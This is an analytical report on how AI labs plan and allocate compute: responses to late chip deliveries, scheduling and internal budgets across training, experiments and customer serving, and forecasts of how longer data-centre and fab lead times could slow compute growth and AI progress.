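Suppose the lab in the example has contracted for four tranches of 33,000 B200s, and the last one arrives on 30 July 2028 instead of 30 April. The other 99,000 chips are working and can run as one cluster. The lab had planned to start training on 30 May and release the model on 1 December.

| Response | Training compute | Release | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
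| Wait for all four tranches | 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 March 2029 | $649 million in rent on 99,000 chips, less the value of other work |
| Start on time with 99,000 chips and stop on time | 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 December 2028 | None |
| Start on time with 99,000 chips and run longer | 10²⁷ FLOP | 12 January 2029 | No extra rent for the run |
| Start on time and add the last tranche after testing it | 10²⁷ FLOP | 24 December 2028 | Engineering work |
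| Rent 33,000 chips elsewhere | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 December 2028 | About $1.17 billion |

Waiting is the worst choice unless the lab has other valuable work for the 99,000 chips in the meantime. If it starts on time with those chips and trains for 167 days instead of 125, it uses the same number of GPU-hours and finishes six weeks late instead of three months late. Adding the last tranche at the end of August, after a month of tests, would cut the delay to about three weeks. This requires software that can add chips during a run, which Google's Decoupled DiLoCo has done in tests at a much smaller scale.

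The smaller run keeps the release date but uses a quarter less compute. By Epoch AI's central estimate, improvements in training methods make up for that loss in about three months. A lab that expects a competitor's model in December might accept the loss, while a lab that needs a clear improvement over its last model might prefer to train for longer.

Renting the missing chips looks expensive even for a well-funded lab. The $1.17 billion rental cost assumes 155 days, including a month of tests, at the late November 2026 price of $9.52 per B200-hour. The lab would save $216 million by not paying for the late tranche in the meantime, so the net cost would be more than $950 million to finish about three weeks sooner than if it added the tranche during the run. It would also have to train across two providers' sites.

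The choices are much worse if the whole site is late, for example because it has no power. The lab has nothing to start with, and renting all 132,000 chips for the run would cost about $3.8 billion instead of $1.19 billion, if any provider had that many free. A lab can reduce this risk by taking its tranches in separate buildings with separate power supplies, as long as the buildings are close enough to work as one cluster. It should also test its software at three-quarters of the planned size before the delivery date, so that it can start without the last tranche.

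## Dividing rented capacity among training runs, experiments and customers

A lab can't add chips quickly, so in any given month its teams compete for the ones it already has. They need chips for final training runs, reinforcement learning, and the experiments that determine how to train the next model. They also have existing models write text or solve problems to produce training data for new ones. The lab needs still more chips to run its models for customers and its own staff.

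OpenAI faced this conflict in March 2025, when it didn't have enough chips to meet demand for its new image generator. It moved some chips from research to serving customers, which its president, Greg Brockman, later called "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that a year later, usage across the industry was still growing faster than the cost of computing was falling. Established labs often complain that they lack the capacity for speculative research, according to Fortune (2026).

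### How labs have divided their compute

The best evidence of how labs divide their capacity comes from their spending. The table separates spending on research and development (R&D), which includes final training runs, from the cost of serving customers. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai published their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Lab and period | R&D compute | Share of R&D spent on final runs | Serving customers |
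|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | – | $2.7 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – |

Denain and Wu (2026) calculated the shares for final runs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimated the training compute of each released model, converted it to dollars using an assumed utilisation and price per GPU-hour, and divided the total by the lab's R&D spending. The rest of that spending went to experiments, data generation, and models the labs never released.

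These shares are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending, and it could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The OpenAI total also depends on an assumption. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI took the $1 billion to mean $2 billion of spending in 2024. If OpenAI spent only $4 billion on R&D compute, final runs would still have taken only about 12% of it.

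Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail, and researchers stop to find errors, while a final training run keeps its chips busy most of the time.

A training run can account for a small share of a year's spending but occupy a large share of the chips while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's R&D budget would have been enough to rent about 285,000 H100s all year. The GPT-4.5 run would therefore have occupied between 14% and 35% of them while it lasted.

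A planner can use these shares to check a budget. If the $1.19 billion example run were a lab's only final run of the year, and final runs took 10–23% of its R&D compute spending, it would spend about $5–12 billion on R&D compute that year.

Serving customers took about 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and 40% of Anthropic's in 2025. The OpenAI figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI derived the Anthropic figure from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin. Both splits may have changed in 2026, because Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone than on compute in all of 2025.

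Use by a lab's own staff is growing especially fast. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a use took 1% of a fixed stock of chips and doubled every month, it would take 64% after six months. More efficient models would slow this growth, but a lab planning its capacity a year ahead can no longer treat staff use as negligible.

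### How a scheduler decides which job runs

A scheduler is software that decides when each job starts and which chips it gets. One scheduler, Slurm, is the usual foundation for modern GPU clusters, according to *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025). Kueue plays a similar role on clusters that run Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines.

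Suppose two teams share 1,000 GPUs. The pretraining team has a quota of 600 and the reinforcement learning team has 400. A typical day could go like this:

1. The reinforcement learning team is using only 250 GPUs, so the scheduler lends its other 150 to the pretraining team, which now has 750.
2. The reinforcement learning team submits a job that needs 120 GPUs. This is within its quota, so the scheduler interrupts enough of the borrowed work to free them. The interrupted jobs go back into the queue and later continue from their last checkpoints.
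3. By 2 p.m., some pretraining jobs have finished and 300 GPUs are free. The pretraining team submits a test that needs 512. It has the highest priority, so it goes to the front of the queue, but the scheduler waits until all 512 GPUs are available.
4. Another 250 GPUs will come free at 6 p.m. Until then, the scheduler fills the 300 free ones with small jobs that will finish by 6 p.m.
5. At 6 p.m. the large test starts on all 512 GPUs at once.

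The rule in step 3, called gang scheduling, prevents a deadlock. Without it, two jobs that each need 600 of the 1,000 GPUs could each take 500 and hold them while waiting for 100 more, so neither would start.

Filling the gaps, called backfilling, works best when researchers say honestly how long their jobs will take. If a job expected to take four hours runs for ten, it delays the large job behind it. *Kant* (2025) describes a scheduler that lets small jobs go ahead of a large one that can't start yet, but limits the delay. Once the large job has waited for a set time, the scheduler interrupts other work if necessary to make room. In tests with jobs of up to 2,048 GPUs, backfilling put more of the cluster to use, even after accounting for these interruptions.

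Interrupting a job loses work, adds restart time and makes the queue longer. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) points out that this feedback invalidates the standard formulas for waiting times, which assume that jobs arrive independently. A lab that interrupts work often should therefore measure its queues instead of relying on those formulas.

### Long queues and idle chips

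A cluster can have long queues and underused chips at the same time. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers ten days of activity on one GPU cluster. The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for those that needed several, yet the GPUs' average compute utilization was only 29%.

That percentage isn't comparable with the 40% utilisation assumed for the example run. Monitoring software often measures the share of time a chip is doing any work, and a chip can be busy all day while reaching only 40% of its peak speed.

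Fixed quotas are one cause of idle chips. *DeepShare* (2026) examined a university cluster of 219 GPUs, divided among 12 groups with monthly quotas. Researchers submitted most of their jobs during the working day and used up their group's quota in bursts, then left its chips idle until the next busy period. Compute use averaged 19.8% over the week.

Idle GPUs can also be too scattered for a large job to use. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) tested several scheduling methods on records of real jobs. During one 90-minute period, a large job needed more than 30 empty machines. The cluster had enough idle GPUs in total, but small jobs occupied parts of many machines, and most methods left only 20 to 30 machines empty. Under all six existing methods tested, large jobs were blocked for the whole period. The paper's new method, which groups small jobs together to empty whole machines, cut the blocked time to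 about ten minutes.

University clusters run many small jobs, so they probably make idle GPUs look like a bigger problem than they are at a lab doing large training runs. *SAKURAONE* (2026) studied a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. Most jobs were small, but the large ones took most of the GPU time. Jobs on 17 to 32 machines kept their GPUs busy a median of 98.4% of the time. Small jobs spent most of their time at low activity, so a lab's experiments are the first place to look for idle chips.

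Better scheduling can leave fewer GPUs idle. *GFS* (2025) reports on a large production cluster whose new scheduler predicts how many GPUs high-priority work will need and lends out the rest. Between January and October 2024, the share of A100 GPUs assigned to a job rose by 14%. Over the same period, the scheduler interrupted fewer than 10% of low-priority jobs and no high-priority ones. The mix of jobs may also have changed over those nine months, so the scheduler may not account for the whole increase.

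Runway, which makes video generation models, guarantees each team a quota of chips but lets other teams borrow idle ones until the owners need them back. This raised GPU use by more than 20 percentage points, according to *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026). At night, when fewer people use its models, Runway also moves chips from serving customers to research, then moves them back before the morning peak (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026, *Borrowing the Night*).

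### A five-month calendar

A scheduler can divide chips hour by hour, but people have to decide when to give most of a cluster to a final run. Suppose a lab rents B200s from three providers:

- Provider A delivers 20,000 in January and 20,000 in March. Together they form one cluster, which has passed its tests by 1 April.
- Provider B has been supplying 15,000 since last year.
- Provider C will deliver 15,000 on 1 June.

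The final training run needs all 40,000 chips at provider A for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, with the run making progress 90% of the time, that gives about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Experiments and customer serving can use any provider. Serving customers requires 15,000 chips in April and 25,000 from May.

The lab can start the run on 1 April, as soon as the cluster is ready, or on 1 June, when C's chips arrive. The table shows both schedules in thousands of chips, in the order final run / customers / experiments.

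| Month | Chips available | Customers need | April start | June start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 55 | 15 | 40 / 15 / 0 | 0 / 15 / 40 |
| May | 55 | 25 | 40 / 15 / 0 | 0 / 25 / 30 |
| June | 70 | 25 | 40 / 25 / 5 | 40 / 25 / 5 |
| July | 70 | 25 | 0 / 25 / 45 | 40 / 25 / 5 |
| August | 70 | 25 | 0 / 25 / 45 | 40 / 25 / 5 |

If the run starts in April, the lab is 10,000 chips short of what it needs to serve customers in May, a shortfall of 7.4 million GPU-hours. Anthropic's 2025 figures imply about $1.67 in revenue for each dollar spent on serving. At that ratio and a cost of $4 per GPU-hour, the lab would lose about $50 million in sales. Renting the missing chips at the late November 2026 price of $9.52 per GPU-hour would cost $71 million, so it would make sense only if the lab expected the shortage to drive customers away permanently. For two months, the lab also has no chips for experiments,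 and all its customers depend on Provider B.

If the lab starts the training run in June, it can serve every customer but finishes the model two months later. In return, it has 30,000 to 40,000 chips for experiments in April and May, and can apply what it learns to the final run. By Epoch AI's central estimate, two months of progress in training methods is equivalent to about 20% more compute.

The June start also depends more on Provider C. If C is three months late, a lab that started in April is short of chips for customers in May and June, but can then move those customers to A's cluster. A lab that starts in June is short of chips throughout the run unless it postpones again.

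The better choice depends mainly on whether the model's design is settled. If it is, the lab should probably start in April, because $50 million in lost sales is small compared with the $346 million cost of the run, provided the lost customers come back. If experiments are still changing the design, the lab risks spending that $346 million on a model it will soon want to replace.

Lending serving chips at night would help in either case. If half of the 25,000 serving chips are free for eight hours a night, they provide as much computing time as about 4,200 chips running all day. That nearly doubles the capacity left for experiments in June.

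### How labs enforce internal budgets

Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, mentions daily meetings to divide compute among model development, staff use and customers. According to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, Anthropic won't let compute for model development fall below a minimum, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. To divide the rest, the company asks each team what it would do with more chips and compares the expected returns. It can change the split quickly because its software can use the same chips for different kinds of work. Rao didn't say how large the minimum is.

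A lab that promises compute to a team needs to specify more than a percentage. OpenAI publicly promised its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date", spread over four years. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. The team got far less through the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter.

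The wording would have allowed the team's share to shrink anyway. OpenAI's compute stock grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so 20% of the stock at the start of that period equaled about 1% of the stock at the end. A team that needs a lasting share should ask for a percentage of current capacity, or for a number of chips that rises on stated dates, and find out who can take that capacity away.

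Labs can also charge teams an internal price for GPU time. At $4 per GPU-hour, a team with a budget of $2 million a quarter can buy 500,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 2,000 GPUs for about ten days. If the lab charges less at night, teams have a reason to run flexible work then. The right price is what the lab could earn by using the chips for something else, which may be well above the rent it pays. Rao said the compute Anthropic's employees use could instead generate billions of dollars of revenue.

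Prices and quotas work poorly for a final run, because it needs most of a cluster at once. A senior manager usually has to decide whether it is worth delaying everyone else's work. Labs have said little in public about how they make this decision, but a sensible approval would require:

- results from smaller runs that support the forecast for the large one
- a measured utilisation and a full-scale rehearsal
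- fixed dates for the cluster, with a named person who can change them
- results the run must reach by certain dates, and what happens if it doesn't

### Signs of poor allocation

A long queue can form even when a lab has enough chips. To check whether it needs more, the lab should compare the number of chips it pays for with the number assigned to jobs and the number actually busy. It should also measure waiting times separately for small and large jobs, because an average over thousands of short waits can hide a few very long ones.

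| What the lab sees | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Long queues and nearly all chips busy | A real shortage | Cut low-value work or rent more |
| Long queues and many assigned chips idle | Researchers holding chips between experiments | Release chips automatically after a set idle time |
| Large jobs waiting while scattered chips are free | Small jobs spread over too many machines | Group small jobs on fewer machines |
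| One team waiting while another's quota is idle | Fixed quotas | Let teams borrow, with a right to take chips back |
| The same jobs interrupted again and again | Too much work marked as urgent | Limit how many jobs each team can mark as urgent |

Repeated postponement of a final training run is harder to interpret. A delay can be sensible if an experiment has just found a better training method or a provider is late. It is a bad sign if the lab keeps lending the run's chips to customers without getting them back. A minimum allocation for research, like Anthropic's, helps only if it is large enough for the final run. If the minimum is 30,000 chips and the run needs 40,000, the lab can meet the minimum every month and still never have enough chips to start the run.

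Holding chips idle for a run that isn't ready also wastes money. In the calendar example, 40,000 idle chips cost about $27 million a week at $4 per GPU-hour. The lab can avoid most of that cost by running experiments that save checkpoints often and interrupting them when the final run is ready to start.

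## What lead times imply for the growth of training compute

A lab can rent a thousand GPUs within days, but it may wait years for a new campus to be built. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that these longer waits would soon slow the growth of computing at the largest labs. They estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, and they forecast that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Many forecasts of AI progress assume that compute will keep growing at its past rate, so a five-year delay would make their predicted dates much too early.

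### The argument

Nobody knows how much a far larger model would earn, so investors prefer to raise their spending in steps. The second phase of xAI's Colossus site needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousandfold jump from there would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for an increase of perhaps tenfold, then wait to see what the new model earns once it is on sale before deciding on the next increase. A step that takes longer therefore delays the next decision.

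Their table estimates the lead time at each level of investment. A fab is a factory that makes chips.

| What the lab needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
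| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The estimates for purchased GPUs are based on actual orders, such as the six months Meta waited for 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The estimates for the largest projects involve more judgement. Meta's Hyperion site will take four to five years to reach full size, while the developer of the Abilene site planned to finish in about two. Edelman and Ho chose figures near the low end because large sites open one building at a time. For a new fab, they took the roughly three years that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, spent building its Arizona plant, and added time for permits.

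The estimate of one extra year per tenfold increase is a rounded summary of this table. The midpoint of the lead time rises from 1.5 years at $3 billion to 4.5 years at $300 billion, or 1.5 years per tenfold increase. The average rise is about 1.1 years per tenfold increase over the wider range from $30 million to $300 billion. But Edelman and Ho, discussing how they might be wrong, write that the increase could be four months "instead of 8 months", as if eight months were their main estimate. Forecasters should therefore try several values.

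Edelman and Ho count lead time up to a model's deployment, so it should be longer than the procurement lead time, but most of the figures in their table cover only the time needed to get the hardware. Training and testing would add some months at every scale. That changes the growth rate only if those months also increase with scale, and training runs are already close to the length beyond which extending them is no longer worthwhile.

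### Why a rising lead time slows growth

A constant lead time delays the growth of capacity but doesn't change its rate. Suppose a lab's orders grow 2.2-fold a year, the rate Edelman and Ho use for OpenAI, and every order takes two years to arrive. Deliveries then also grow 2.2-fold a year, two years behind orders.

If the lead time rises with scale, the deliveries spread out. At 2.2-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes:

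**1 ÷ log₁₀(2.2) ≈ 2.9 years**

If the larger order also takes a year longer to arrive, the gap between the two deliveries is 3.9 years. The growth rate falls to:

**10^(1 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 1.8-fold a year**

OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, so it would need a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 orders of magnitude, to reach $1 trillion. The table shows when it would reach that level.

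| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Years per tenfold | Yearly growth | A trillion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.2-fold | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | 3.3 | 2.0-fold | Mid-2031 |
| 8 months | 3.6 | 1.9-fold | Early 2032 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 1.8-fold | Second half of 2032 |
| 2.3 years | 5.2 | 1.6-fold | Early 2035 |

The same extra year slows a faster-growing lab more. A lab whose training compute grows fourfold a year takes only 1.7 years for a tenfold increase, so an extra year slows its growth to about 2.4-fold a year.

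### Why the published date is 2035

Adding one year per tenfold increase delays the trillion-dollar cluster by about two years, while Edelman and Ho forecast a delay of about five. They write that the delays "accumulate" but don't give a formula or any further assumption that would explain the difference.

At least two assumptions would come close. One is adding the full lead time of a trillion-dollar cluster (about five years if the table is extended) to the original date of late 2030. That would count part of the wait twice, because the $15 billion of compute in 2025 had already been through its own lead time.

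The other is to assume that investors wait for each step to finish before they pay for the next. If OpenAI reached a trillion dollars in two steps of about eightfold each, the table's figures imply that the first would take around four years and the second around five, so the cluster would be ready in 2034. This fits the idea that investors are cautious, but it is a much stronger claim than that the lead time grows by a year, and the 2035 date depends on something like it.

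The 2.2-fold rate describes growth in spending. It comes from an estimate that OpenAI's yearly compute spending rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computation each year, 2.2-fold growth in spending means about 3.0-fold growth in computing power, and 1.8-fold growth in spending means about 2.4-fold. A forecaster who uses 1.8 as the growth rate in a model that counts FLOP will therefore predict too sharp a slowdown.

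### Ordering years ahead

A lab can offset a longer lead time by ordering earlier. To keep deliveries growing 2.2-fold a year, it has to place each tenfold larger order 1.9 years after the last one instead of 2.9, so its orders grow about 3.3-fold a year. This is possible only if someone will pay for each order before it is clear that the last one was worthwhile.

Anthropic's recent orders suggest that some investors and suppliers will commit money without waiting for each model to pay off. In December 2025 the company told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. The deals it had announced by September 2026 could cost as much as $517 billion over about a decade, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months. The two spending totals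 cover different periods, so they don't give a growth rate.

Epoch AI found that lenders also acted before Anthropic's revenue surged. In early 2026, they arranged much of the nearly $50 billion behind its first building programme. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip loan as the first of a series that could support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. The staged payments depend on racks arriving, not on how much earlier racks have earned.

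Investors can also learn from the revenue of models already on sale. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late August. It describes a feedback loop in which revenue pays for compute, compute makes better AI, and better AI brings in more revenue. Investors get new revenue figures every few months, far more often than a lab finishes a new campus. Those figures are weaker evidence about whether a model ten times larger will pay for itself, which is the question Edelman and Ho think investors will want answered.

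Advance orders also cover only part of the growth ahead. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing of 2 November, put the commitments it will incur before the end of 2030 at around $448 billion. That would pay for growth of roughly 1.5-fold a year from its current spending of about $40 billion a year. Growth of 1.8-fold a year would cost about $760 billion, and 2.2-fold about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic has time to order more, since it doesn't yet need to order most of what it will use in 2030. But Rubio-Licht also reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet even its present obligations. If that growth doesn't come, the next round of orders will probably be smaller. Advance ordering is therefore a good reason to doubt a slowdown in 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt one in 2030.

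### Delivery in phases and faster building

A campus that takes four years to finish can start earning money after one year. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 470,000 in December 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects it to reach 1.7 million in March 2028. Investors can judge the first buildings, and a lab can train on them, long before the last one opens.

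Phased delivery shortens the wait for information more than the wait for capacity. A final training run that needs the full 1.7 million can't start sooner because the first buildings are finished early. Phasing can also delay the later buildings, because a developer may want to find the faults in one building before committing to the next.

Developers can sometimes build much faster than the lead times in the table. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Edelman and Ho also mention applying for permits before securing funding, a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and robots that speed up construction. They doubt that all of this together would prevent a slowdown.

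Shorter lead times would raise the growth rate only if they reduced the extra time that larger projects take. If every project finished six months sooner, labs would gain six months once and then grow at the same rate as before. If every lead time halved, the extra time for each tenfold increase in project size would also halve, to six months, and spending would grow about 2.0-fold a year instead of 1.8-fold. To remove the slowdown, builders would have to finish the largest projects as quickly as the small ones. Colossus was a data centre of about 100,000 GPUs, so the speed of its construction is little evidence of how quickly a new fab or a multi-gigawatt power plant could be built.

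### Giving training a larger share

The argument applies most directly to a lab's compute stock. Training compute can grow faster than the stock for a while if the lab gives its final runs a larger share of the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Edelman and Ho think labs could sustain that rate for one to two years after their spending slows.

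Other figures allow a rough check on that estimate. If computing power grows 2.4-fold a year and training compute grows fivefold, the share of a lab's chips used in the final training run has to double every year, unless runs get longer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run probably used between 14% and 35% of the chips its R&D budget could rent. A lab willing to devote half of those chips to one run would reach that limit in about six months if it started at 35%, or 21 months if it started at 14%. To keep up the same growth after that, it would have to take chips away from serving customers or leave too few for experiments.

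Serving customers has taken a growing share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI estimates that R&D accounted for about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about half of its compute in 2025. Anthropic, by contrast, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers and moved that compute to R&D, its R&D compute would less than double. Most of the compute it could shift to larger training runs is already within R&D, and shifting it would take chips from the experiments that improve the next model.

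### Renting from a rival

The quickest way for a lab to get a large cluster is to rent one that another lab already has running. By renting Colossus 1, Anthropic increased its end-2025 capacity by about a quarter. The planned wait was one month, whereas we would have expected a year or more based on the table.

Renting computing from SpaceX sped up Anthropic without adding chips to the world's supply, since SpaceX had that much less for its own models. The deal matters a lot for a forecast of Anthropic's next model, but it changes a forecast of total computing only if Anthropic's rent helps SpaceX pay for new sites.

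The leading labs can also take capacity from the rest of the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, their share reaches 80% in about three years.

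After that, the two labs' compute can't grow much faster than the supply of chips. To keep growing fourfold a year, they would need the industry to more than double its yearly investment, which is already approaching $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Once chip supply limits the leading labs, the long lead times for fabs and power plants in the table would affect them directly. Until then, a lab with enough money can avoid part of the wait by outbidding someone else.

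### What the figures since 2025 show

Spending, the stock of chips and training compute can grow at different rates. Higher prices raise spending even if the stock stays the same, and training compute also depends on how much of the stock a training run gets.

Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The table combines these figures with others from Epoch AI and the training compute estimate above.

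| What grew | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | To 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute stock | 4-fold | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| World compute stock | 3-fold | 2025 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3-fold | August 2024 to mid-2026 |
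| Training compute of the largest models | 5-fold | Long-run trend |

Neither lab's spending growth has slowed to 1.8-fold a year. OpenAI's has risen from the 2.2-fold that Edelman and Ho started with to about threefold, based on its plan to spend around $50 billion in 2026 after about $16 billion in 2025.

Higher prices explain some of the growth in Anthropic's spending, but not most of it. Its spending grew about 4.8-fold a year between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. If the short-term half of that quarter's bill carried a premium as high as 75%, removing the premium would reduce the growth rate to about 3.9-fold a year.

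World supply has grown more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Quarterly figures can also jump. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

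If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. The stock tripled in 2025 partly because it was still small compared with the new chips arriving. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent growth therefore depends on taking a larger share each year.

Capacity can be measured in ways other than peak chip speed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A lab whose new chips are especially good at serving customers could meet the same demand with fewer of them and use the rest for training. The 4.6-fold estimate is weak evidence of how fast those chips would train a model.

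Training compute is the hardest quantity to check. Epoch AI has little data on the largest closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend mostly describes the period before the forecast. Growth in spending isn't a reliable substitute, because a lab may have used the extra money to serve customers.

### How far one year tests the forecast

A lab whose compute grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold has about 18% less compute after one year, 33% less after two and 45% less after three. Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI's compute stock at the end of 2025 runs from 28% below the central estimate to 25% above it, so one year of data on the stock is not enough to distinguish the two rates. Spending growth of three- to fourfold is far enough above both rates to show that the slowdown had not begun at these two labs by late 2026.

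The 2026 deliveries don't rule out the slowdown. Labs ordered much of that capacity earlier, when their orders were far smaller, and got some of the rest from sites that were already running. The longest lead time in the table applies to spending of around $300 billion. If OpenAI kept tripling its spending each year from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach that level early in 2028. Deliveries in 2028 and 2029 will therefore be a much better test of the argument than those of 2026.

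Some plans for those years already imply slower growth. OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it aims to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to 龙. To get there from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, its power would have to grow about 1.7-fold a year, compared with threefold a year in the previous two years. If computing power per watt keeps improving at its recent rate, OpenAI's computing power would grow about 2.3-fold a year. This is close to the 2.4-fold a year that results from adding one year of lead time per tenfold increase.

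The match doesn't prove that lead times are the cause. OpenAI may instead expect to run short of money, power or customers. It has also raised its plans before, increasing its forecast of compute spending to 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion in August. If the higher figure covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it still implies growth of only about 1.6-fold a year.

The largest individual sites may also be about to grow more slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. In June 2026 it forecast that Colossus 2 would set a record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and that no site would beat it until October 2027. It expected the record to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year from July 2026. Sites that Epoch AI hadn't yet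 identified could raise the record sooner, but sites that large take so long to build that few of those finishing in 2027 could still have been secret in mid-2026.

### What slower growth would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

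Their model has two parts. A lab's results depend on training compute multiplied by the quality of its methods. The methods improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Less compute therefore slows progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Because both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates in the past, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule:

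**growth of time horizon = constant × growth of R&D compute**

Growth here is on a logarithmic scale. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this with two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same methods and differ mainly in training compute, so the time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all the models explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, and 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of data for their size. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

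They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. Under that forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would on the past trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after compute growth has slowed.

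The same rule gives a rough estimate of the effect of longer lead times. The table is based on the assumption that spending grows 2.2-fold a year when the doubling time is seven months.

| Scenario | Growth in spending | Growth in computing power | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra lead time | 2.2-fold | 3.0-fold | 7 months |
| One extra year per tenfold increase | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold | 8.6 months |
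| A trillion dollars only in 2035 | 1.6-fold | 2.1-fold | 10.3 months |

Five doublings would take 35 months in the first case, 43 in the second and 51 in the third. A forecast of AI progress therefore depends about as much on whether a trillion dollars is reached in 2032 or 2035 as on whether there is any slowdown at all.

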